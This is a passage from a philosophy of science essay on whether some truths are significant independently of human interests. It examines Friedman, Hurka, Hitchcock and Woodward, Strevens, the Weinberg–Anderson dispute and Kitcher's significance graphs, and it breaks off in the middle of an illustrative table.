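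For comparison, we could use "and" to join 100 unconnected regularities, such as the temperature at which tin melts and the length of an elephant's pregnancy, into one sentence. But that sentence divides back into the same 100 parts, so the count stays at 100.

By Friedman's measure, a newly discovered regularity that fits with nothing else reduces our understanding, because it adds to the number of regularities we must accept without explanation. Henri Becquerel's discovery of radioactivity in 1896 was one such case, since nobody could explain where the rays came from, but hardly anyone would call it a step backward. Friedman could reply that he was measuring how well we understand what we accept, and that a new puzzle does leave us with more to explain. If so, a discovery can be significant for some reason other than the understanding it immediately brings.

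Hurka (2024) avoids this result because, like Kvanvig and Lynch, he gives every known truth at least a little value. He considers a threshold below which knowledge would be worthless, but dislikes the consequence that any number of truths just below it would be worth less than a single truth just above it.

Hurka argues that a truth's value increases with its generality, and he distinguishes two kinds. A truth has intrinsic generality if it concerns many objects, times and places, as the laws of motion do. Its relative generality depends on how many other truths the person who knows it has actually used it to explain. Hurka finds both ideas in W. D. Ross, who ran them together. Hurka defends the value of intrinsic generality partly by saying that knowledge matches the mind to the world, and knowing a more extended truth matches the mind to more of it. This is close to Treanor's idea that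 weighty truths contain more truth. Hurka adds that the value of intrinsic generality must level off, since otherwise one law of nature would be worth vastly more than any particular fact.

Comparing the two rankings requires weights, and these are only illustrative. A person gets one point for each regularity or law they know, 10 more for each law because of its intrinsic generality, and half a point for each regularity they have explained with that law.

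| What the person knows | Laws saved, by Friedman's count | Points, by Hurka's ordering |
|---|---|---|
| The law and the 100 regularities, with the explanations worked out | 99 | 101 + 10 + 50 = 161 |
| The law and the 100 regularities, with no explanations worked out | 99 | 101 + 10 = 111 |
| 100 unconnected regularities | 0 | 100 |

Both rankings put the law first, but they differ on how much better it is. The unconnected regularities score nothing on Friedman's count, while Hurka's ordering makes them worth more than half as much as the law with everything it explains. The rankings also differ in the second row, because Friedman's count depends on what follows from what, even if nobody has done the derivations, while Hurka's relative generality requires someone to have done them. For Hurka, then, working out the consequences of a law we already accept makes our knowledge better.

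The order can even reverse. To answer the objection that a person who knows one truth can infer endlessly many others, Hurka sorts truths into a large but finite number of kinds and gives little or no value to further truths of the same kind. If the 100 consequences of the law fell into only 10 kinds, and only the first truth of each kind earned a point, the first row would score 10 + 1 + 10 + 50 = 71. If the unconnected regularities belonged to 100 different kinds, they would keep their 100 points.

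The result therefore depends on the sorting, which Hurka says nature doesn't provide. We have to decide which kinds of knowledge are better to have. This does not yet make significance depend on interests, because Hurka thinks some things are good whether or not anyone wants them. But it means that facts about what explains what don't determine the ranking alone.

### How far an explanation holds

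Friedman and Kitcher ask how much a theory explains. Explanatory depth concerns how well it explains any one thing. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) hold in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* that an explanation shows what an outcome depends on, so that we can say what would have happened if things had been different. One of their examples is a formula that gives a plant's height as a fixed amount for each unit of water plus a fixed amount for each unit of fertilizer. The formula helps explain the height if it would still have been roughly right if a gardener had used more or less water.

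They call such a change an intervention if it affects the outcome only through the changed factor. Watering the plant with a high-pressure hose that damages its stem would not count. A generalization is invariant under an intervention if it still holds after the change, and an explanation is deeper when its generalizations are invariant under a wider range of interventions. The plant formula is invariant under only a narrow range, and fails, for instance, if the gardener gives the plant a whole season's water on the last day. A theory of how plants take up water and grow should hold in many cases where the formula fails, and would give a deeper explanation.

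Under Galileo's law, the height in meters from which an object falls is 4.9 times the square of the time in seconds it takes to land. The law is invariant under modest changes of height, but it fails on Mars and for heights that are large compared with the Earth's radius. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius as variables, so we can use them to work out how long the fall would take if either were different, and to explain why Galileo's law holds on Earth. Joining Galileo's law to the Boyle-Charles law with "and" would cover more systems than Galileo's law alone, but we would learn nothing more about what the time of a fall depends on. Like Friedman, Hitchcock and Woodward therefore don't treat such a conjunction as a better explanation, but they reach this result without counting laws.

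Strevens (2011) argues in *Depth* that a good explanation of an event gives its causes but omits every detail that makes no difference to whether the event happens. When a brick breaks a window, the brick's exact speed affects where the cracks run, but the window would have broken at many other speeds, so the exact speed is not part of the explanation. Physicists explain Boyle's law, that the volume of a gas is inversely proportional to its pressure, by pretending that molecules are infinitely small and never collide. Strevens thinks this false assumption is useful because it shows that collisions make no difference to whether the law holds.

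Strevens points out that we call explanations "deep" for two reasons. Some explain an event at a level close to its physical details, and others attribute it to something strikingly general. His account requires both, so an explanation should describe the event's physical causes as abstractly as possible while still implying that the event occurs.

### When depth and unification disagree

Hitchcock and Woodward give two cases in which depth and unification rank results differently. The first compares two circuits of nerve cells, one found in animals as different as snails and humans, and the other in only a single species of snail. The generalizations about the first circuit cover far more animals, so they rank higher by unification. But they might hold under exactly the same interventions as the generalizations about the second circuit, and then the two explanations would be equally deep.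 We learn nothing more about what the first circuit's behavior in a snail depends on by learning that humans have it too.

If a laboratory could study only one of these circuits, most biologists would surely choose the widespread one. Unification therefore seems the better guide to importance here, even if Hitchcock and Woodward are right about what makes an explanation good. Human interests may also affect the choice. If the rare circuit were in human brains and the widespread one in thousands of species of snail and worm, many would choose the human circuit, and not only for its medical value.

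The second case is the generalization that the microwave radiation left over from the big bang has a temperature of about 3 degrees above absolute zero throughout the universe. It covers all of space, and physicists can use it in many derivations, so it seems to unify a great deal. But it has no clear range of invariance, because it is hard to say what intervening on it would involve, and slightly different conditions in the very early universe would have made it false. Hitchcock and Woodward conclude that it explains nothing.

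The detection of the cosmic microwave background radiation in 1965 was one of the most important discoveries in cosmology, mainly because it was strong evidence for the big bang. A truth can evidently be important because of what it supports or what explains it. An objectivist can accept this by saying that the temperature of the radiation is important because it supports the big bang theory, and that the theory is important because of what it explains. This seems right for the radiation, but it gives up the simple claim that each truth is as important as what it explains.

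Hitchcock and Woodward also argue that Kitcher's version of unification has trouble allowing for degrees of explanation. A man who takes birth control pills does not become pregnant, but the pills don't explain why. Kitcher's reason is that our beliefs are more unified if we always explain such cases by the person's sex. This implies that an explanation that unifies less than its rival explains nothing, so Galileo's law explains nothing now that we have Newton's laws, and neither do Newton's now that we have Einstein's. If Kitcher said instead that less unifying explanations are merely worse, the pills would explain a little. A measure of importance needs degrees, and depth provides them more naturally. The pills fail completely, because the man would not have become pregnant without them either, while Galileo's law succeeds over a limited range.

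Depth is also limited as a measure of importance because Hitchcock and Woodward define it by comparing generalizations that explain the same outcome. By their definition, Newton's laws explain a fall more deeply than Galileo's law does, but we can't use it to judge whether a deep explanation of why plants grow matters more than a shallow explanation of why stars explode. Scientists need comparisons of the second kind when they choose between research programs.

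### What counts as one law

Friedman assumed that the unifying law counted as one law when he gave it a score of 99. But the law of gravity is equivalent to a pair of laws, one about bodies near the Earth and another about all other bodies. Someone who had studied only falling stones could have good grounds for accepting the first without having any for the second. The law of gravity then counts as two laws by Friedman's test, and we could turn it into 100 or 1,000 by dividing space more finely. Friedman admits that he has nothing very illuminating to add about when one law is acceptable independently of another.

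An objectivist can object that "near the Earth" is an arbitrary boundary and count laws only in a joint-carving vocabulary, one whose terms match the world's own divisions. But this measure works only if the world has such divisions. Counting patterns of argument requires the same restriction on vocabulary, because the number of rules a pattern needs depends on the language. In English, "All emeralds are green" has one blank-filling rule for every date, while a speaker who has only the words "grue" and "bleen" needs one rule for emeralds examined before 2100 and another for the rest.

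The early Kitcher could not easily have accepted this help. Barra explains that Kitcher held a "minimal" realism, on which the world exists independently of our descriptions but its natural kinds and causal mechanisms do not exist before our ways of representing them. If we partly create our categories, whether a theory counts as unified depends partly on us.

Counting interventions is no easier than counting laws. *Invariance and Explanatory Depth* points out that Hitchcock and Woodward include possible interventions as well as actual ones. When a driver changes gear with a movement of the hand, infinitely many slightly different movements would have worked as well. So any generalization that is invariant under one intervention is invariant under infinitely many, and all explanations would be equally deep if depth depended only on the number of interventions.

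Hitchcock and Woodward have a good answer when the range of one generalization contains the whole range of another and more. The first is then wider even if both ranges are infinite, as Newton's laws are wider than Galileo's. As with bodies of knowledge, though, inclusion doesn't help when the two ranges only overlap. For such cases Woodward suggests asking which interventions are more important, which he says depends on the context in which someone wants the explanation. This would undermine the objectivist's third premise if the context included what people want to know. *Invariance and Explanatory Depth* considers comparing the variety of interventions instead, but finds that neither variety nor importance always picks the better explanation. For example, when we want to know why some water in a freezer is frozen, we prefer a cause that is no more specific than the effect requires, even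 if a different generalization would answer a greater variety of questions.

### Whether the most fundamental science matters most

Physicists have argued over a practical version of the same question. In *Dreams of a Final Theory* (1992), Steven Weinberg asked why a piece of chalk is white. It is white because it absorbs hardly any visible light, and it absorbs so little because of how the electrons in its atoms and molecules behave. Quantum mechanics and the properties of electrons and atomic nuclei explain that behavior, and we can then ask why those are as they are. If we start by asking why the sky is blue, the questions soon lead to the same physics. Weinberg pictured these chains of questions as arrows of explanation that converge on a common source. He took this to be a fact about nature, not a recommendation about how to do research. He considered particle physics the most fundamental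 science because it is closest to that source.

In "More Is Different" (1972), the solid-state physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws, but denied that we could start from those laws and reconstruct the universe. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top, and it turns inside out about 30 billion times a second. Sugar molecules from living things obey the same quantum mechanics, but they are much larger and keep their shape, so chemists describe them with concepts not needed for ammonia. Anderson thought that each new level of size and complexity calls for new laws and concepts, and that discovering these takes as much creativity as particle physics does. He added that the more particle physicists discover about the fundamental laws, the less relevant their discoveries seem to the rest of science.

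Anderson and Weinberg disagreed less than their later dispute before Congress suggests. They took opposite sides over the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas that Congress canceled in 1993, but Weinberg said explicitly that by "fundamental" he did not mean that other fields needed particle physics to progress. A truth can lie at the end of every chain of explanation and still be almost no help to a chemist. So Anderson's argument does not refute Weinberg's picture, but it shows that a fundamental truth need not be important in Feynman's sense of shedding light on other problems.

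Philosophers have similarly disputed whether lower-level explanations are always better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes Elliott Sober's argument that they are. Sober thinks the worst we can say about extra physical detail is that it "explains too much", and that only physics can, in principle, give a complete account of the causes of every event. Smoking causes lung cancer through many different chemicals, and Sober holds that citing the chemicals gives the deeper explanation. One objection is that any single chemical makes a difference in only a small share of cases, while smoking makes a difference in most.

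Strevens's account gives Anderson further support. If a good explanation omits whatever makes no difference, then the explanation of why gases obey Boyle's law omits most of particle physics. In Anderson's own field, magnets and liquids behave similarly near certain critical temperatures, though they consist of very different materials. Physicists explain the similarity by showing that it depends on features such as symmetry and the number of dimensions, not on microscopic details. Discoveries about such features can also help lower-level science. In 1963 Anderson used the theory of superconductors to suggest how particles that carry forces could acquire mass, an idea that led toward the Higgs boson.

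None of this favors the interest-dependent view. Someone who thinks the laws of solids are as significant as the laws of particles can still hold that both are significant because of what they explain. But significance can now be ranked objectively in more than one way, since the truths that come last in a chain of "why" questions need not be the ones that make a difference to the most things.

### What sets the weights

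Most of these accounts combine several measures that can conflict. Kitcher wants many conclusions from few, stringent patterns, but adding one more pattern may yield many more conclusions. Hitchcock and Woodward list seven ways one generalization can be more invariant than another, and note that these can compete. A general theory of how firms behave may reveal more about what prices depend on than a careful description of one industry, but predict that industry's prices less accurately. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Depth* explains that Strevens's procedure looks for the best combination of generality, accuracy and cohesion, where cohesion means roughly that the causes in an explanation are of one physical sort. The equations ecologists use for both lions hunting zebras and spiders catching flies lack cohesion, so they do not give a deep explanation on their own by Strevens's standard,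 though critics object that ecologists seem perfectly happy with them.

If no fact about the world determines how much accuracy to give up for a given gain in generality, perhaps our purposes do. An engineer and a cosmologist might reasonably weigh the two differently.

Objectivists can reply that many rankings survive any reasonable choice of weights. Newton's laws beat Galileo's law on accuracy, range and number of consequences, and any law of physics beats a count of sand grains on nearly every measure. Where the measures conflict, perhaps neither truth is more significant. Whether Canada is bigger than India depends on whether we mean area or population, but nobody concludes that the size of countries depends on what we want. This reply seems sound to me, but it gives objectivists only a partial ranking. Funding agencies and researchers mostly have to choose between projects that each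 do better on some measure, so their choices depend on how they weight the measures.

An objectivist must also say why explaining more is better. Barra complains that Kitcher never directly says why we should value unified beliefs. The opening of Kitcher's *The unity of science and the unity of nature* (1994) suggests how hard this is. Copernicus, Maxwell and Darwin all wanted unified theories. Someone who believes that a wise creator made nature simple has a reason to expect it to be unified, but without such a belief we seem to have no right to assume that it is. The demand for unity might then have to be justified by its benefits to us, either easier thinking or more efficient research.

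The best reply is that unification often reveals connections that exist whether or not they make thinking easier. Poincaré gave an example from astronomy. Over a year, the planets seem to loop back on their paths, nearby stars shift slightly against more distant ones, and all stars shift a little because light takes time to reach a moving observer. Someone who thinks the Earth stands still has to treat it as a coincidence that all three cycles take exactly one year, while a Copernican can explain them all by the Earth's motion around the Sun. A being with unlimited memory could store the three cycles separately, but it would be missing a fact about the world if it did not know they had a common cause.

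Physicists' practice also suggests that they want more than convenience. Some philosophers see laws of nature as tools suited to creatures with our needs and limitations. Blanchard argues in *Best-System Laws, Explanation, and Unification* that this view has trouble making sense of some key features of fundamental physics. For example, physicists have spent decades looking for a theory that unites gravity with quantum mechanics, although the two existing theories already give engineers the predictions they need.

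A defender of the interest-dependent view can accept that common causes are real and that physicists want to find them for their own sake. Wanting to know why things happen is itself an interest, and a being without it could learn that the three cycles have one cause and not care. The objectivist's first premise was that science aims at understanding. Kitcher came to think that science has no such aim apart from the purposes of the people who pursue it, and he gave up the idea that it aims at a unified account of nature.

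## Kitcher's argument that science has no aim independent of human interests

In *The Advancement of Science* (1993), Kitcher still hoped to identify goals for science that everyone could endorse, whatever their society wanted. He compared scientists to children working on a huge jigsaw puzzle, though he admitted that there might be no complete picture to assemble. Darwin and his critic Richard Owen were working on the same puzzle, since both wanted to explain the diversity of living things. Truths were significant if they identified natural kinds, stated unifying principles or helped fill in the picture in some similar way.

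Kitcher reversed this view in chapters 4 to 6 of *Science, Truth, and Democracy*. A year later Kitcher (2002), in *The Third Way*, granted that the philosopher Helen Longino was right to find the whole earlier idea suspect. His argument against it goes roughly like this:

1. If some truths are significant whatever anyone wants or is curious about, then science has an aim that does not depend on those interests, and the significant truths are the ones that serve it.
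2. The serious candidates for such an aim are finding the laws of nature, giving a unified account of nature, discovering the fundamental causal processes, and achieving objective understanding through explanation.
3. Nobody can say why the first three would be worth achieving without appealing to practical benefits or to God.
4. The fourth separates significant truths from trivial ones only if the sciences form a unified system, and they do not.
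5. So no truths are significant whatever anyone wants or is curious about.

Kitcher eliminates candidates one at a time, so his argument can't exclude any he didn't list. Treanor's proposal that weightier truths contain more truth came a decade later, and nothing on Kitcher's list corresponds to it.

### Why no atlas serves every purpose

Kitcher prepares for the argument by comparing theories with maps, and Brown explains the comparison with three examples. A topographic map shows elevation but gives little help to a visitor trying to cross a city. An electoral map shows districts and how people voted in them, and usually leaves out rivers and roads. A subway map distorts distances and sometimes directions, because passengers mainly need to know where to change trains. Each map is useful partly because it omits what the others include, and combining all three on one sheet would make the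 result worse for every purpose.

An ideal atlas would be a collection of maps that served any purpose anyone might have. Kitcher writes that "there is no good reason to believe in the ideal atlas", since people have endlessly many purposes and keep acquiring new ones. Only the territory contains enough information for all of them, so no collection of maps could serve them all.

Maps that reflect our interests can still be accurate. Kitcher holds that a good map has to conform to the place it represents, while our concerns determine what it should include and how precise it should be. A subway map that shows a train stopping at a station it skips is wrong, whatever passengers think or want. But whether the map should show hills depends on what it is for.

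The comparison shows that accuracy can be objective even when the choice of what to represent is not, but it doesn't show that science works this way. People make subway maps to get around, so naturally the contents depend on that purpose. An objectivist thinks that some inquiry has no purpose except finding out what the world is like, and might prefer to compare that inquiry to a geological map, whose lines follow real boundaries between kinds of rock. Kitcher replies that our changing interests also affect which boundaries we draw. He had long argued that biologists can legitimately divide organisms into species in more than one way. But people's interests could influence which boundaries they draw even if some boundaries were deeper than others, as Sider thinks they are.

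Kitcher allows that the ideal atlas would make more sense if we could construct all other maps from a basic set. The equivalent in science would be a fundamental theory from which every other theory followed. The fourth premise of his argument is that there is no such theory.

### What would be so valuable about the laws of nature?

Kitcher tests each proposed aim by asking, "What would be so valuable about gaining that?" Engineers can use the laws of nature to build bridges, but that gives the laws only practical significance. Someone who believes that God laid down the laws could say that learning them brings us closer to God's mind. Brown reports that Kitcher finds it hard to think of any answer besides practical and theological ones. Kitcher says the same about a unified account of nature and about the fundamental causal processes.

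Physicists wanted the Superconducting Super Collider to study processes of this last kind. In *Unacceptable Images*, the opening chapter of the book, Kitcher imagines how those he calls "the scientific faithful" would defend the machine. They would say that discovering the Higgs boson is worthwhile for its own sake, just as it is valuable to know how our planet formed, but Kitcher's test requires them to say more.

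But nobody can say more about anything that has final value. If we keep asking what things are good for, we eventually reach something, perhaps happiness, that we value only for its own sake, and we can't name a further benefit that makes it valuable. If the lack of a further benefit counted against knowing the laws of nature, it would count against happiness too. So if the test demands a further benefit, it begs the question against anyone who thinks that some knowledge is valuable for its own sake.

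Perhaps Kitcher is only asking the objectivist to make it less puzzling why someone with no use for the laws of nature, and no curiosity about them, would be better off knowing them. That is a fair request, because many people would find this puzzling, while few are puzzled about why it is good for pain to stop. But many physicists do not find it puzzling, and Kitcher's own account has the same difficulty. He traces epistemic significance to natural curiosity, and Brown objects that he says little about why it would be valuable to know the things we are naturally curious about. Kitcher could answer that they are worth knowing because we want to know them. This answer works only if wanting to know something can make it worth knowing, which is the point in dispute.

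Kitcher's better objection to the first three aims is that scientists answer many important questions without pursuing any of those aims. His 2013 list of examples includes whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the universe, when human language evolved, and whether animals other than humans can count. He says that every question on the list is significant apart from any use we might make of the answer, and that none is significant because we are looking for a general law. The list also includes which animal is the natural host of the Ebola virus, which is a poor example because most people who want to know are hoping to prevent outbreaks. Historians are even harder to fit under one aim. Some try more to convey what it was like to be in a battle, or to be a convict shipped to Australia, than to explain why anything happened.

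Kitcher also had a more personal reason to give up unification. A tower's height explains the length of its shadow, but the shadow's length does not explain the tower's height. As a unificationist, Kitcher tried to account for this by arguing that only the first pattern of explanation belongs to the most unified system. He even suggested that facts about what causes what derive from facts about what explains what. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright asked how ordinary people manage to make causal judgments, and Kitcher replied that they absorb patterns of explanation early in life. Cartwright answered that even her young daughter could tell him that the cat was lapping up the milk. Kitcher came to see his idea as desperate. He still thinks that unification is one virtue an explanation can have, particularly in high theory, but no longer that it underlies all the others.

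These examples are good evidence that science has no *single* aim of the kind Kitcher once proposed. But it could have several aims that do not depend on our interests, just as friendship and knowledge could both be good in themselves. An objectivist could say that a truth is significant if it states a law, identifies a cause or reconstructs part of the past. Kitcher would then ask why a detailed history of someone's desk drawer is trivial, and the objectivist would need a way to tell important histories from unimportant ones.

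### Why objective understanding needs a unified science

The same difficulty arises for the fourth aim, objective understanding, which Kitcher considers the most promising. We have objective understanding when we grasp the facts and relationships that make explanations correct, no matter who asks for them. But trivial facts have correct explanations too. One grain of sand lies two millimeters from another because of the wind, the slope of the dune and where both grains were before. If objective understanding required every correct explanation, explaining the grains' positions would contribute to it just as explaining the origin of species does.

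Kitcher therefore says the aim fails if it gives us "simply a long list of potential explanations, one for each context". It needs a system in which some truths provide most of the explanations. The best-known proposal is the unity of science, which arranges the sciences in levels with physics at the bottom. Scientists would define each science's terms using those of the science below it, and then derive its laws. Truths near the bottom would explain nearly everything above them, while the position of a sand grain would explain almost nothing. Weinberg similarly describes explanations as converging on a common source.

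Kitcher thinks the sciences don't fit together in this way, and Brown lists his reasons. Scientists have reduced one theory to another in some cases, but most of these involve a single law or a small group of laws. Much of science has little to do with general laws at all. The definitions are also hard to find. For example, money can be metal, paper or an entry in a bank's computer, so an economist could hardly define it by its physical properties. Finally, many sciences are concerned with the form of a process, and processes with the same form can occur in very different materials.

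### More boys than girls

Kitcher illustrates this last point with an example about births. In a large human population, more boys than girls are born every year. Kitcher asks why this was true of London in 1700. Someone could try to answer by tracing the physical history of every birth in the city that year, including which sperm reached which egg and which pregnancies survived. Adding up the results would give the right totals, but we still wouldn't know why boys outnumbered girls, or why we should expect the same thing the next year, when all the details would be different.

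The biologist Ronald Fisher gave a better explanation in terms of natural selection:

1. Every child has one mother and one father. If there are fewer men than women among the adults, men therefore have more children on average than women do.
2. Parents with an inherited tendency to have sons will then have more grandchildren than other parents, and the tendency will spread. If women are scarcer, a tendency to have daughters will spread.
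3. So the population should end up with about as many men as women at the age when people start having children.
4. If boys are more likely than girls to die before that age, more boys than girls have to be born.

Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of every 100 girls survive to adulthood, but only 76 of every 100 boys. About 105 boys must then be born for every 100 girls to give equal numbers of adults, since 76 percent of 105 is about 80.

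The example counts against the idea that a complete physical account would contain everything we could want from an explanation. It also counts against the third aim, since we could know all the fundamental causal processes behind the births without understanding the pattern. But it doesn't show that the better explanation is better because of our interests. Strevens thinks that a good explanation leaves out whatever makes no difference, and almost none of the physical details made a difference here. If other sperm had reached other eggs, boys would very probably still have outnumbered girls, and that fact about London's population doesn't depend on the interests of the people studying it. Kitcher himself says that Fisher's explanation works by fitting the births into a unifying theory, which is what an objectivist who values unification would say.

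Our interests affect which question we ask. Parents who want to know why their own child is a boy need to hear about the sperm that fertilized the egg, not Fisher's theory. Kitcher concludes that nothing counts as the explanation of an event until somebody has asked a particular question about it. Even if he is right, it does not follow that importance depends on interests, because some questions could be more important than others no matter who asks them. The question about London might matter more than the question about one child because its answer applies to so many populations. So Kitcher needs a further premise, that only our interests can make one question more important than another. He supports it mainly by arguing that every other way of sorting truths fails.

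### Two filters that let everything through

An objectivist might accept that the sciences are not unified and look for another test that separates important truths from trivial ones. Kitcher considers two. On the first, a truth is important if it belongs to the full causal history of some event. This test excludes some important truths. Fisher's theory, for example, describes a balance to which populations tend to return, and that balance is not among the causes of any particular birth. The test also admits trivial truths, because any truth will be part of some event's causal history. If a grain of sand blows into a camera and ruins a photograph, where the grain lay that morning is part of the photograph's causal history.

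The second filter counts how many explanations a truth contributes to. The grain's position at noon helps explain its position one second later, half a second later, a quarter of a second later, and so on. If time is continuous, the position at noon contributes to as many possible explanations as there are points on a line. A law of nature cannot contribute to more than that, so the law and the grain's position get the same count.

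Kitcher is right that these filters fail. The second fails for the same reason we could not count truths or interventions. However, two infinite collections with equally many members can still differ in another kind of size. A two-meter line has as many points as a one-meter line but is twice as long. An objectivist could look for a measure of explanations that works like length, although nobody has found a convincing one.

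Inclusion gives a clearer answer in some cases. Suppose a complete explanation of a physical event has to include the laws it relies on. Then the basic laws of physics help explain everything that the grain's position helps explain, along with countless things that have nothing to do with the grain. So the laws rank higher, whichever events we want explained. This doesn't settle the dispute, though, because people with any interest in explaining events could rank the laws first for that reason. Magnus makes a similar point about bodies of knowledge. Someone who thinks significance depends on interests can agree that knowing more is better than knowing strictly less. As before, inclusion doesn't help when two truths explain different things.

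### Rejecting the hierarchy without rejecting every ranking

In *The Third Way*, Kitcher contrasts monists, who think that scientists aim to contribute to a single, complete and true account of nature, with pluralists, who think that the representations we want may be partial and need not fit together into one account. He doubts that the idea of a complete account is coherent, and is sure that we could never have one. He suggests that monists treat significance as objective, while pluralists treat it as relative to our mental capacities and changing interests.

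This combines two separate disagreements, one about whether a complete account of nature is possible and one about whether significance depends on human interests. A person could think that no complete account is possible and still think that Darwin's theory is more significant than a count of the feathers on one finch, regardless of what anyone wants to know. If the sciences do not form one hierarchy, there may be no answer to whether a result in psychology matters more than a result in chemistry, but many other comparisons could still have answers.

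Dale Jamieson, reviewing the book in Issues in Science and Technology, complains that Kitcher often sets out two extreme positions and then rejects both in favor of a moderate one. Jamieson calls this the "Goldilocks strategy" and says it lets Kitcher avoid the most plausible versions of the views he rejects. The complaint seems fair here, because an objectivist can hold that some truths matter more than others without defending a complete hierarchy of sciences, which is the most ambitious form the view could take.

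Kitcher can reply that even a partial ranking needs a standard, and that he has looked for one without success. This is a serious challenge to objectivists, who still have to say what makes Darwin's theory more significant than the feathers. But they could appeal to depth, range or the number of different kinds of thing explained, all of which are less crude than Kitcher's two filters. Objectivists therefore have more work to do, but Kitcher hasn't shown that their view is contradictory.

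### What Kitcher keeps, and Longino's response

In *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, Kitcher is still a realist about truth, and he also defends the objectivity of evidence. Some critics of science argue that the evidence always fits more than one theory, so scientists must rely on their social or political values to choose between them. In the book's third chapter, *The Ideal of Objectivity* (2001), Kitcher replies that this problem is less serious than it has sometimes seemed and doesn't prevent scientists from aspiring to objectivity.

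Kitcher gives the example of a chemist who hears from critics that his research is full of the values of middle-class European men, and answers that he is just trying to analyze the molecules. Kitcher thinks the charge is absurd if it means that those values somehow appear in the molecular structures the chemist reports. But the critics have a better case if they are asking why chemists study these molecules and not others. Some questions now seem interesting for their own sake because of practical projects that earlier generations pursued.

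Some founders of thermodynamics, the science of heat and energy, wanted to understand steam engines. This history shows that interests influenced what scientists studied, but not that the laws of thermodynamics matter only because of those interests. People looking for better engines may have discovered something that was important anyway.

Interests can also affect which truths scientists notice. Kitcher describes how, before the 1970s, researchers studying primate dominance concentrated on fights between males. When more women entered the field, they paid attention to other events and found that apparently subordinate males could have many offspring by making friends with females. The researchers' interests affected what they noticed, but not whether those males fathered offspring.

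In *Science and the Common Good*, a review of Kitcher's book, Longino says that the main change from his earlier views is that he now rejects any single standard of significance. She welcomes this because it opens questions about the goals of research to moral and political debate, but she adds that some readers will feel he remains too close to his earlier views about knowledge. Her own pluralism is more radical than his. She thinks the sciences may offer several adequate accounts of the same phenomena that are "not consistent with each other".

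Kitcher (2002), in *Reply to Helen Longino*, grants that scientists use many systems of representation and that at any given time some of the representations they accept probably contradict each other. But he insists that all the accurate ones are consistent. Niels Bohr's early model of the atom, in which electrons jumped between fixed shells, contradicted classical electromagnetism. Kitcher says that scientists typically treat such a conflict as a reason for further research. He thinks that Longino's own examples from biology contain no real contradictions. An ant colony can be like a single organism in some respects and like a collection of organisms in others, just as two accurate maps can show different things.

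Kitcher and Longino therefore agree that there is no single standard of significance, but disagree about whether adequate accounts of the world must be consistent. Kitcher's position has an advantage in the dispute over significance because, if accurate representations can't conflict, our interests can determine what we investigate without determining what we find.

Kitcher combined the same two views in his later work. In 2013 he described explanations as answers to significant questions and said that significance is a pragmatic matter. But he also held that people can't make just anything count as an explanation by being interested in it. A horoscope doesn't explain why someone fell ill, even if it is what the patient wanted to hear. He argued that there are real limits on which facts are relevant to a question, although the kinds of relevance form "an untidy collection, one we don't know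 how to define".

Kitcher concedes that there are objective limits on what explains what, even though philosophers, including Kitcher himself, tried for decades to state them in general terms and failed. An objectivist can reply that if those failures don't show that explanatory relevance depends on our interests, then the failure to find a general standard of significance doesn't show that significance depends on them. Kitcher could answer that the cases differ, because we can recognize a bad explanation without consulting anyone's interests but cannot recognize a trivial question in the same way. Whether this is true depends on where the significance of our questions comes from, which Kitcher's negative argument does not establish.

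## How questions inherit significance, and the place of natural curiosity

Kitcher's account of significance starts from the fact that most scientific questions matter because of other questions. A roundworm's genome is a long string of the letters A, C, G and T, and a list of them is of little interest by itself. Yet Kitcher (1999), in *The Hegemony of Molecular Biology*, considered the mapping and sequencing of nonhuman organisms, including worms and flies, the most important work in biology that the Human Genome Project was paying for. With a complete sequence, biologists can find out which genes are active in which cells, and this may give them clues to how an animal develops from an egg. People wondered about that development long before anyone had heard of genes. Kitcher therefore has to explain both how one question gets its significance from another and where significance comes from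 in the first place.

### Significance graphs

Kitcher represents the first of these with a significance graph, a diagram in which arrows connect nodes. Each node is a short piece of text that states a question or a claim, or names a technique, a piece of equipment or a part of the natural world. A node inherits significance from any node with an arrow pointing to it. In Magnus's example from Kitcher's graph for developmental biology, how cells switch genes off is significant because the mechanisms of cell division are, and those are significant because the development of organisms is. A root question has no arrows pointing into it, so it inherits its significance from no other question.

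Every graph represents what people working in a field know at a certain time, and shows it from a particular perspective. Biologists could draw one graph for their whole field and another around a single discovery, and both could be correct.

Significance doesn't always pass from grand theories down to details. Brown mentions several ways work can inherit it. Answering a technical question may help answer a larger one, data may serve as evidence for a claim, and a theory may suggest new experiments. Sometimes two pieces of research make each other more significant. The mathematician James Murray modeled the coats of mammals with equations for two chemicals that react and spread through the skin. He derived from them that a spotted animal can have a striped tail but a striped animal can't have a spotted one. As Kitcher points out, such a model gives biologists a reason to look for the chemicals,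 and finding them would help confirm the model.

Two trivial questions can't make each other significant through inheritance. Suppose that the number of e's in a library and the number of commas each inherit half of the other's significance, and get none from anywhere else. Each then has half the significance of the other, which is possible only if both have none. Significance has to enter the graph from outside, through the roots. This is how Kitcher escapes the regress that arises if a truth is significant only because it leads to other significant truths.

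### The syphilis graph, with weights

Magnus draws a small graph of medical questions before the discovery of the bacterium that causes syphilis. Its root is the question of how to maintain human health. Arrows lead from there to what causes syphilis and how doctors can treat it, and from these questions to how cases vary with climate and season. After the discovery, physicians no longer needed seasonal patterns as a clue, so the arrows to the question about seasons disappeared, and new questions about the bacterium became significant instead.

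Only the connection between the two questions changed. People cared about health as much as before, and the seasons affected the disease as they always had.

The graph shows which questions are significant but not how significant each one is. Kitcher introduces quantities in "Well-Ordered Science," the tenth chapter of *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, where he imagines well-informed citizens deciding what research to fund. The citizens decide how much they want various outcomes, and experts estimate the chances that each project will deliver them. We can similarly add weights to a graph, using invented numbers.

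Suppose there are two root questions. How to maintain human health has a weight of 80, and how living things function and grow has a weight of 20. Each arrow carries a fraction that represents how much experts expect work on one question to help with the other. The health question passes a quarter of its weight to the question of what causes syphilis, which therefore gets 20. Three projects compete for money:

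- Searching patients' tissue for a microbe under the microscope gets 0.5 of the weight of the question about the cause.
- Surveying how cases vary with the seasons gets 0.3 of the weight of the same question.
- Studying how sea urchin embryos develop gets a quarter of the weight of the question about living things.

| Project | Health 80, living things 20 | Health 40, living things 60 | Health 80, living things 20, after the discovery |
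|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope search | 20 × 0.5 = 10 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | Finished |
| Seasonal survey | 20 × 0.3 = 6 | 10 × 0.3 = 3 | 20 × 0 = 0 |
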